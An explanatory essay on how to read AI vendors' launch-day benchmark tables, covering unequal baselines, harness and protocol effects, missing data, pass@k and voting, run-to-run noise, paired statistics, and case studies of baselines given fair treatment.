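# How to read vendor-reported benchmark claims: unequal baselines, missing data and results that cannot be checked

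## What a vendor's benchmark claim contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Companies that build AI models run each new model on dozens of benchmarks and publish the results on launch day, usually in a table that also lists competing models. Journalists quote these tables, and customers use them to choose products. The *vendor* is the organisation that built the model and benefits if it looks good, such as a large AI lab or a firm selling a wristband that detects heart problems.

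OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 model, is a typical example. Its table has one column for the new model, one for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and four for models from Anthropic and Google. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, the new model scores 57.9% and the best rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scores 55.8%, an apparent lead of 2.1 points. Most of the information a reader needs to judge such a lead is either in the footnotes or not given at all.

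### The parts of the claim

The *test items* are the individual questions or problems. Two companies can use different sets of items under the same benchmark name. For example, the figures on OpenAI's page for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, cover only the tasks that work without internet access.

The *model version* matters because one product name often covers several models. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its table differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some of the outside testers' prompts or Anthropic's system passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester could therefore score Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

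The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and time limits during a test. Many authors call it a "scaffold". For a multiple-choice quiz, it may be little more than a prompt template, but it does far more for an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list what the harness controls: what text the model sees at each step, how tool calls work, how the model's output is read, when to retry, how to shorten an overlong history, and when to stop.

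Many current models also have an *effort setting*, which controls how much they reason before answering. More reasoning generally raises both scores and cost. OpenAI's table includes the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so each score is the best result across settings, and the reader cannot tell which setting produced it.

A benchmark score also depends on the *number of attempts* the model gets at each task. On SRE-Bench, where the model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Both figures are correct, but only the 88.0% is comparable to a rival's single-attempt score.

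The *scoring rule* grades each output and combines the grades into one number. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against the answer key, a test suite can run the model's code, or a second language model can grade an essay. The rule also determines whether incomplete work earns partial credit. Medical papers often report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a score of 0.75 does not mean that the model got 75% of patients right.

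The last two parts make the claim a comparison. A *baseline* is any system, method or group of people that the vendor compares the headline model with. The *margin* is the headline model's score minus the baseline's.

The *protocol* is everything an evaluator has to set before scoring: the items, prompts, harness, budget, attempts and scoring rule. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the word just as broadly, as the full set of procedures in an evaluation. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. An easily overlooked part of the protocol is the *data-access conditions*, meaning the information and tools that each compared system was allowed to use. If only one of two models can search the web, the benchmark is a different test for each.

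### Why a score belongs to a model together with its protocol

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) writes a score as S(m, c, j), the result when model m runs in harness c and scorer j grades it. A leaderboard fixes c and j and reports one number per model, which people then read as a property of m. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) adds terms for how the developers tuned the system and what resources they allowed it. The margin is the difference between two such scores, and it isolates the difference between the models only when all the other terms match.

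The other terms can change a score enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Without retraining, the same model scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

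Published scores for the same model can differ even on simple tests. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has two published scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation harnesses.

Running every model under identical conditions can still be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, and a bare harness may lack a feature that a model depends on. OpenAI made this complaint about ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports that no leading model got past the first level of one game with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. The International Network sensibly recommends that marking always be the same for every model, but that the strictness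 about prompts and settings depend on what the evaluator wants to learn.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes two legitimate kinds of comparison. A controlled comparison keeps tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either a shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. The other kind gives each system its strongest credible setup, and OpenAI asks evaluators to label the result as a comparison of systems. A table that mixes the two is unfair if it shows the vendor's model in its best setup and the rival in a standard one.

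### One sentence, taken apart

Suppose a launch post contains the sentence "model A scores 75%, ahead of B at 70%". A reader of that sentence does not learn:

- how many test items there were, and whether A and B faced the same ones;
- which version of B the vendor used, and whether a newer one was already on sale;
- which harness each model ran in, and whether anyone tuned A's harness on the test itself;
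- how much reasoning, time and money each model could spend;
- whether 75% is a single attempt, an average, or the best of several;
- what each model could look up;
- who or what graded the answers;
- what happened to runs that crashed and questions that a model refused;
- who measured B's 70%;
- which other benchmarks the vendor ran and left out of the post.

The number of questions in a benchmark can change how a claim should be read. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, points out that GPQA Diamond, a well-known test of graduate-level science, has just 198 questions. A five-point lead there amounts to about ten questions, a difference that can be due to luck.

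A vendor should disclose all this somewhere, though not necessarily in one sentence. OpenAI's playbook has a similar list of what an outside evaluator's report should disclose, including the number of retries and the cost of the run. A reader may reasonably hold a vendor's own table to the same list. However, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2026 along with draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

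### An unequal baseline

A baseline is unequal if it is weaker than the system a reader would want to see compared, or if it ran under a different protocol from the vendor's model. Weak baselines include old versions of a rival and untuned simple statistical methods. A difference in protocol can make the vendor's model look better by comparison even when the vendor has picked the right rival.

OpenAI's launch table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology news site TNW first repeated these figures without a caveat, then explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the standard harness and the 99.9% from a more generous one. When both models use the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 54.9 points rather than 92.1.

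Many unequal baselines begin as an *imported score*, which the vendor copied from another report or leaderboard rather than measured itself. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, describes an early case. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it took its figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 from OpenAI's announcement of March 2023. By then OpenAI was selling a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could find scores for both. Anthropic's report did mention in a footnote that higher GPT-4 scores existed, and Chan did not think the company had acted unreasonably. Importing a score saves work and is often harmless, but the comparison then depends on someone else's test protocol, including any undocumented parts.

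It helps to ask who measured each score. A *first-party score* is one that the vendor measured, and a *third-party score* is one that somebody else measured. Batzner and colleagues built a shared database of evaluation results that records this for each entry and, separately, whether the number comes from a fresh run or from a document. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists two further categories, "collaborative" and "other", which are useful because rivals measure each other's models. For example, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself for the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional. It did not build those models, but it benefits if they score low, so it makes sense to treat that score as first-party in the comparison.

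### Data missing in three places

Some of a model's input data can be missing, for example when someone takes off a smartwatch at night. The evaluator can exclude that person, fill the gap with an estimate, or use a model that accepts gaps, and each choice can favour a different system.

Some runs may also produce no result because software crashes, a server times out or the model refuses to answer. Suppose A attempts 100 tasks, 20 runs crash, and A solves 60 of the remaining 80. A scores 75% if the vendor drops the crashed runs, but 60% if it counts them as failures. The lower score puts A behind B's 70%, provided B's figure also counts its crashes as failures. The vendor can also replace missing answers with another model's. In the HealthBench Professional row, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 wherever Anthropic's service refused a question meant for Claude Fable 5.1, so the score in the Fable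 column belongs to a mixture of two models.

Finally, scores can be missing from the table. OpenAI's row for the genetics benchmark GeneBench Pro has 37.1% for the new model, 32.3% for its predecessor and a dash for each of the four rivals. The new model has the highest score in that row, but readers can't tell from the row whether it scores higher than its rivals.

The *missingness protocol* is the rule for handling missing inputs, runs or scores. Like the rest of the protocol, it should be the same for A and B, and the vendor should set it before seeing which of them it favors.

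### Results that outsiders cannot check

The remaining fault concerns how far an outsider can check a result. There are three quite different degrees of checking, which people blur when they call a result simply "reproducible" or not.

| Degree of checking | What the outsider needs | Faults it can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | The model version, test items, harness and enough money | Most of them, including a baseline that does better under equal conditions | Whatever changed in the model or its servers since the vendor's run |
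| Recomputing the score from released outputs | The model's answer to every item, and the scoring rule | Marking errors, dropped items, crashes that vanished from the count | How B would have done in A's harness; extra runs that the vendor threw away |
| Only reading the description | The vendor's text | Mismatches that the vendor admits to | Everything the vendor left out |

Recomputing a score deserves more attention than it gets, because it takes little effort and requires no access to the model. It requires the answer to each item, and Batzner and colleagues include an optional file for these answers in their database format. A percentage in a table is not enough, because a reader cannot tell from a score of 75% that twenty runs crashed.

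Customers cannot check some benchmark claims themselves. OpenAI reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test without the safeguards used in the public product. The model that customers received at launch refuses to write such attacks. There are good reasons for the refusal, and the score may well be right, but an ordinary customer cannot repeat the test.

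### Why vendors mark their own work

On launch day, hardly anyone but the vendor could have tested the model. The vendor has had it longer than anyone outside and can run the version without safeguards, and buyers want numbers at once. Outside evaluators start later and face obstacles. Some withheld their private test questions from Claude Fable 5, for example, because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days.

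The other reason is cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one independent project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, at about $40,000 for a single run of each combination of 9 models and 9 benchmarks. Eight runs of each, enough to show how much the results vary, would cost around $320,000. A frontier lab can easily afford that, but a university group may not be able to.

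A vendor's score for its own model is still evidence, and sometimes better evidence than an outsider's, because the vendor knows how to run the model. Outsiders often run an open model through another company's servers, and Epoch AI found such companies cutting answers short, returning empty answers and, in one case, ignoring the effort setting. Epoch AI considers these faults the biggest source of evaluation errors and says they affect new models most. For that reason, the International Network advises outside evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

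Although critical of press releases, Chan considers outright fraud rare and specific statements about benchmark results almost always correct. If a vendor reports that A scores 75%, ahead of B, the 75% is probably true of some run of A. The comparison is less reliable because it also depends on how hard the vendor worked to get a good score out of a competitor's product. Chan would accept a large gap as a sign that A is better, but would not treat differences of under one point as meaningful on tests where all the models already do well.

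## How unequal conditions create a margin

Two equally good models can score many points apart if they are tested under different protocols. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap for the most common protocol differences.

### Splitting the margin in two

Let A(P1) be the score of model A under protocol P1, and B(P2) the score of model B under protocol P2. A vendor that tests its own model one way and the rival another way publishes the margin A(P1) − B(P2). Adding and subtracting B(P1), the score B would have got under A's protocol, splits this margin in two:

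A(P1) − B(P2) = [A(P1) − B(P1)] + [B(P1) − B(P2)]

The first bracket is the *like-for-like margin*, the difference between the models' scores when both run under P1. The second is the *protocol effect*, the number of points B would gain by moving to P1. If the models score equally under P1, the like-for-like margin is zero and the protocol effect accounts for the whole lead. Readers cannot calculate either part from the table, because both contain B(P1), which the vendor has not measured or not published.

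Alibaba tested its own model and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on three video benchmarks in two settings, and its technical report *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) gives all the scores needed for the comparison below. In the static setting, the model interprets the video directly. In the agent setting, it uses Alibaba's Qwen Code software to plan, call tools and search the video for evidence. The table shows the margins Alibaba would have reported if it had compared its own agent scores with Gemini's static ones.

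| Benchmark | Qwen, agent | Gemini, static | Apparent margin | Like-for-like margin | Protocol effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVideoBench | 67.8 | 65.2 | +2.6 | −2.3 | +4.9 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 71.3 | 71.0 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| LVOmniBench | 73.6 | 70.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | 0.0 |

Alibaba published agent-setting scores for both Qwen and Gemini. Without Gemini's agent scores, Qwen would have seemed to lead on all three benchmarks. With both models in the agent setting, Qwen leads on only one, and Alibaba says plainly that Gemini is ahead on the other two.

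A protocol can help one model much more than another, so the gain for the vendor's own model can be a badly wrong estimate of the gain for a competing model. On LVOmniBench, the agent setting added 10.3 points to Qwen's score and nothing to Gemini's. To measure the competing model's gain, somebody has to run it under the vendor's protocol.

Protocol effects can be larger than these. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the Terminal-Bench in OpenAI's launch table, raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. Most vendors publish scores with the limits on, but the published Qwen scores are with the limits off. A table that combines the two gives Qwen an advantage of about that size.

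### Several attempts at each task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This chance, averaged over a benchmark, is the pass@k score. With p = 0.4 and k = 4, the chance of four failures is 0.6^4, or 13%, and pass@4 is 87%. If one copy of the model got a single attempt at each task and another copy got four, they would score 40% and 87%.

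Real gains are smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60 scores 40% whether it gets one attempt or a thousand. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for pass@k as 1 minus the mean of (1 − p_i)^k across tasks, where p_i is the chance of solving task i in one attempt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the simple formula is an upper bound, which a model reaches only if every task is equally hard for it. They measure the spread in difficulty by the correlation between two attempts at the same task, which is 0 when all tasks are equally hard and 1 in the always-or-never case. For two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, they estimated correlations between 0.41 and 0.61. If the correlation is 0.5 and the difficulties follow a beta distribution (a flexible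 family of curves between 0 and 1), the 87% drops to about 63%.

That is still 23 points more than the single-attempt score, and over half of the gain comes from the second attempt. Later attempts add less and less. In this example, halving the share of unsolved tasks eventually takes nearly six times as many attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports similarly regular curves for models given many attempts at each problem.

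In measurements on coding agents, repeated attempts raised the score by less than the simple formula predicts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix reported faults in real software. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, while the formula predicts a pass@5 of 88%. On the game-development tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent solved 11 tasks (37.9%) in one attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two and 18 (62.1%) within three, while the formula predicts 76% within three.

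Reporting pass@k can be reasonable. For example, a programmer with a good test suite can let an agent keep trying until the tests pass. When k is 4, a user without such a checker has four answers and no way of knowing which is right, whereas the benchmark's scorer has the answer key.

### Majority voting

Majority voting runs the model many times and submits its most common answer. A customer could do the same, since it doesn't require an answer key, so a majority-vote score is closer than pass@k to what a product can deliver. It still isn't comparable to a rival's score from a single attempt.

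Bay and Yearick calculated both kinds of score from published logs of repeated attempts:

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, 10,000 attempts | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, 256 attempts | about 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting added 10 points in one case and about 18 in the other, then stopped helping. On MATH-500, the score had levelled off by about 64 attempts. With enough votes, the winner is the answer the model gives most often, which for this model was correct on 45% of the problems. On the rest, extra votes only make a wrong answer more certain to win.

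Voting can even lower a score. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on every question, and its wrong attempts all give the same wrong answer. In five attempts, it has a 92% chance of being right at least once, but the right answer has only a 32% chance of winning the vote. If the wrong answers were scattered, a 40% success rate could easily be enough to win. A footnote therefore needs to include both the number of attempts and how the vendor turned them into one score.

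### Publishing the luckiest run

A vendor can also run the whole benchmark several times and publish the best total. This raises the score much less than taking the best attempt at each task, because good and bad luck on individual tasks mostly cancel out within a run. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty about 1.87.

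Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations between runs of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, publishing the best of five runs adds about 1.7 points to the average score, and publishing the best of twenty adds about 2.8. These estimates assume that scores are normally distributed, which seems reasonable here because 11 of the 12 sets of runs passed a standard test for normality. In one set, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs and scored 26.4% in its best, a gain of 2.5 points with no change to the model or the test.

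Setting the model's temperature to zero did not stop the variation, although it should make the model pick the most likely next word every time. Small numerical differences in how the servers process requests are enough to make an agent take a different series of steps.

For comparison, GPT-6 Astra led by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A lucky run could produce a lead that size on SWE-bench Verified, though that does not mean OpenAI picked one.

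### Unequal tuning

Vendors also choose between configurations, such as prompts, tool settings and effort levels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) expresses this choice as a formula. If H is the set of settings tried and s(h) is the score with setting h, the tuned score is the maximum of s(h) over all h in H, or the minimum if s(h) is an error rate. Adding settings to H can raise the maximum but never lower it. If a vendor tries 100 settings for model A and only the default for model B, A will probably score higher even if A and B are the same model.

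Researchers have long known that unequal tuning can make one model look better than others. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) semi-humorously lists searching for the best settings for your own model while leaving the others on their defaults.

A comparison can still be unfair when both sides get the same number of tuning trials. Dahl and colleagues compared AdamW, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, with itself. They simulated tuning with 20 trials from a narrow range of settings and 20 from a broad range that contained it. Both ranges seemed reasonable beforehand, but the narrow one gave better results on all eight test problems. For one image classifier, the median error rate was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. A vendor usually has a much better idea of which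 settings suit its own model than of which suit a rival's.

Unlike a lucky run, a better configuration brings a real improvement that customers may also get. In practice, the best score out of many configurations reflects both luck and real improvement. Vendors can remove the luck by choosing the settings on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another, as Minhas and colleagues recommend for machine learning generally. The comparison is still unequal if nobody tuned the rival.

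### Luck in the choice of tasks

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its makers might have written, and a different sample would give a different score. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks in one run, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing it beside every score.

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose scores appear in launch tables, has 113 tasks. For a score of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/113), or about 4.1 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from about 67% to 83%.

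The standard error of the difference is larger still if the two scores are treated as unrelated, because it combines both errors: √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Suppose A solves 85 of the 113 tasks and B solves 79, which is close to the 75% and 70% in the earlier launch-post example. A's lead is 5.3 points, with a standard error of 5.9 points.

A better method is a *paired comparison*, which compares the models task by task. Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose A alone solves 14 tasks and B alone solves 8. The lead is still 5.3 points, but its standard error is now 4.1, and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +13. This interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with the models being equally good. Tossing a fair coin 22 times would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 in 29% of cases.

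Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and similar variances, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example mistakenly has it falling by only a third, from 1/6 to 1/9; the formula gives 1/12.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary error of one model's score. By that rule, a single run of each model on 113 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same probability, at the same score level, would require around 1,600 tasks.

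Repeated runs shrink the error further. Epoch AI reports DeepSWE results from four full runs per configuration, charting the average single-attempt score and keeping pass@4 separate. Four runs of 113 tasks reduce the error less than one run of 452 tasks would, because the extra attempts are at the same problems. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, Bay and Yearick's formula makes four attempts equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the error of a 75% score falls from 4.1 points to 3.2.

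Averaging over repeated runs helps more when the comparison is paired. Pairing has already cancelled much of the variation in difficulty, so most of what remains is usually run-to-run noise, which averaging removes. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical pairs of models, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

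Some published error bars reflect only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on the 500 tasks they used, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Wang gives the example of two models whose answers never vary, one answering 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and the other 52. Repeating the test would give the same result every time, but that result would be poor evidence that the second model is better on new questions.

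Related questions, such as several about one passage of text, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP. Launch tables also usually contain more than two models, so a reader who picks out the largest gap is selecting partly for luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once.

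None of these methods corrects for an unequal protocol. If B ran with a tight time limit and A ran without one, adding tasks and runs gives a more precise estimate of a difference that still includes the effect of the time limit.

### What to ask for

The most useful number to request is B's score under P1. If the vendor can't supply that, A's score under P2 also allows a fair comparison, and is often easier for the vendor to get because the vendor controls A. The two comparisons may disagree, but a lead that holds under both is much more convincing than a lead under only one.

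The vendor should also say how many attempts it gave each model at each task, how it combined those attempts, how many full runs it made, and how many configurations it tried for A and for B. Readers need these details to judge how much to subtract from a score. If they know that a score is the best of twenty runs, for example, they can subtract a couple of points.

Readers can ask for a paired 95% interval on the margin, or for each model's result on every task, which is needed to calculate one. Separate error bars for the two models are a poor substitute because they don't show how often both models succeeded on the same tasks.

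Calculation shows how large a margin these practices can create, but not whether a given vendor used any of them. Some evidence on vendors' scores for their own models is reassuring. Gupta and colleagues ran models from seven families in one harness, with small adaptations for each family, and averaged five runs. In 61 of 66 cases, the published score was within or below their 95% interval. If vendors were routinely presenting pass@4 scores as single-attempt scores, many more published scores should have been above the interval. A lucky run would be harder to detect, because on Terminal-Bench 2 an interval based on 445 attempts extends four or five points each way for a mid-range score. The study also doesn't test how carefully vendors run their rivals' models.

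## Experiments that give the baseline equal treatment

The way to find out how much of a real lead comes from unequal conditions is to treat the baseline fairly and measure again. In an early example from medical research, *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) tested models that use a phone's location records to predict how stressed or happy its owner is.

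### Predicting mood from phone data

DeMasi and her co-authors used two public datasets in which people carried a phone and rated their own mood. Only 15 of 48 people in one dataset and 31 of 116 in the other had enough data to use. The researchers used the location records to calculate measures such as how far each person moved in a day, how much time they spent at home and how routine the day was. They then trained standard machine-learning models to predict that day's mood rating.

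They compared the models with two simple baselines. A *population baseline* guesses the whole group's most common answer for everyone on every day. A *personal baseline* guesses each person's own most common answer, or their average if the answer is a number on a scale.

Suppose one student is stressed every day and another never is. The population baseline is wrong half the time. A model that has only learned to identify the student is right every time, although it can't tell a bad day from a good one. The personal baseline does equally well without any phone data.

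With the real data, too, the models that DeMasi and her co-authors trained on each person's own records easily beat the population baseline, but not the personal one. In predicting whether a student would have a stressful day, the model was wrong 29.1% of the time and the personal baseline 29.2%. In the other dataset, the model did 1.8 points better than the personal baseline on stress and 2.2 points worse on happiness. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

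The models were slightly worse than the personal baseline at predicting the level of stress or happiness in all three tests. This comparison was a little unfair to the models, because the researchers calculated each person's average from all their days, including the day to be predicted, whereas the models never saw that day's rating. With 30 days per person, the minimum the researchers accepted, this lowers the baseline's error by about 3%. The models were behind by roughly the same amount, so the result is better described as a tie.

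DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of this kind and found that about 77% gave no personal baseline. They recommend reporting each participant's *user lift*, the model's improvement over that person's baseline. Their own study had few participants, drawn from the general population. People with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the personal baseline easier to beat.

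### Machine learning against ordinary equation solvers

A baseline can also be unfair because it does a harder task than the new method. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied claims about partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as air flow and heat change across space and time. An ordinary solver divides space into a grid and calculates an approximate answer. A finer grid makes the answer more accurate but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

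McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair speed comparison:

- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often timed their network against the very accurate solver that had generated its training data. That solver would also have been much faster on a coarser grid. Without this rule, a solver could appear to be far faster than itself.
- Compare with an efficient numerical method for the equation in question. Some ordinary methods are hundreds of times faster than others on the same problem.

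They searched for articles up to April 2023 that applied machine learning to fluid-related equations and compared its speed or computing requirements with those of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. Of those, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The more common fault was comparing methods at unequal accuracy, which occurred in just over 40 articles, while 25 used an inefficient standard method. The fair articles tended to report smaller gains.

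The two physicists then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The table gives six of them.

| Machine-learning method | Result with the original baseline | Result with the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier Neural Operator | about 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | about 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
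| Machine-learning-accelerated fluid dynamics | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Learned discretization | 4 to 8 times fewer values to compute | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| Neural solver for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger baseline beat the machine-learning method. In the other three, the machine-learning method kept an advantage, but a smaller one. The Fourier Neural Operator's remaining sevenfold advantage was measured with the network running on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop's ordinary processor.

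Seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. They offered every article's authors a chance to object and received 15 replies covering 23 articles. Seven replies agreed, six disagreed and two added information, and McGreivy and Hakim changed seven table entries as a result. One of the original teams had already reached the same conclusion after testing its fluid-dynamics approach against a better solver and finding that solver much faster.

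They also found that researchers mention speed mainly when it makes their method look good. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 61 mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract. Only five did so in a sample of 60 articles about a different technique, which specialists know to be slower than ordinary solvers.

Nobody should quote the 79% as a figure for today's AI models, but the two rules still apply. For instance, a claim in a launch post that a model is "five times cheaper" needs to be based on costs at equal quality. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, later found that language model developers re-ran rival models under one setup in only 8 of 40 technical reports.

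### Transformer changes in one shared codebase

The Transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to it, usually in papers reporting that the change helps. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase at Google. They trained the variants on the same data, with nearly the same settings, and tried to match each one to a standard 223-million-parameter model in either size or computation.

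Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped either were small, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Several others that helped came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test. Those ideas may have been better, or a method may work best in the software where its inventors developed it.

Narang and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that they may have built some variants incorrectly. They asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was right. The second is that the shared settings suited the standard Transformer, which people had been refining for years, better than the variants. They argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. They also point out that some variants should have suited the shared settings by chance, yet very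 few did well.

They did test the tuning objection on one variant, the Universal Transformer. With the shared settings, its prediction error (the "loss") was 2.40, against 2.18 for the standard model. After 25 attempts with different settings and sizes, they lowered it to 2.265. That was still worse than the standard model, but tuning had closed about 60% of the gap. A test with identical settings can therefore identify the better model and still greatly exaggerate its lead.

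Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and larger models. They used the same training settings throughout and scored each model on 12 tasks. They also trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

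At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven were too close to the baseline to tell. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of the changes has any effect. After a strict correction for this, only two improvements remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 points. One of the two, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

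Other results at the larger size are more favourable to the new designs than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained seven other promising variants at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of these had not been statistically distinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size. The researchers trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven variants look better. But if scores vary as little at this size as they did at 1.2 billion parameters, the run would have to have been very unlucky to explain the gains. Some of the changes probably do help, but too little to show up reliably in one small experiment.

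### The same model in different harnesses

For agents, the most informative experiment is often to keep the model fixed and change the software around it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands for searching and editing code. They compared this setup with simpler ones on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software-repair tasks.

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Without a worked example | With a worked example |
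|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 16.3% | 18.0% |

The paper's introduction gives SWE-agent's advantage over the command line as 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. In like-for-like comparisons, the advantage is 7 points when both setups get the example and 9 when neither does. SWE-agent is clearly better either way, and the paper reports all the scores needed to calculate these margins.

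The paper's other headline comparison probably understates the effect of the harness. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5%, against 3.8% for the best previous system. That older system made a single attempt from retrieved files and could not run anything. It also used a different model, Claude 3 Opus, and with GPT-4 Turbo it solved 1.3%.

Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo in the older setup (3.8% against 1.3%) but lower in SWE-agent (10.5% against 12.5%). Each setup treated the two models identically, but Yang and colleagues had designed SWE-agent's commands for GPT-4 Turbo.

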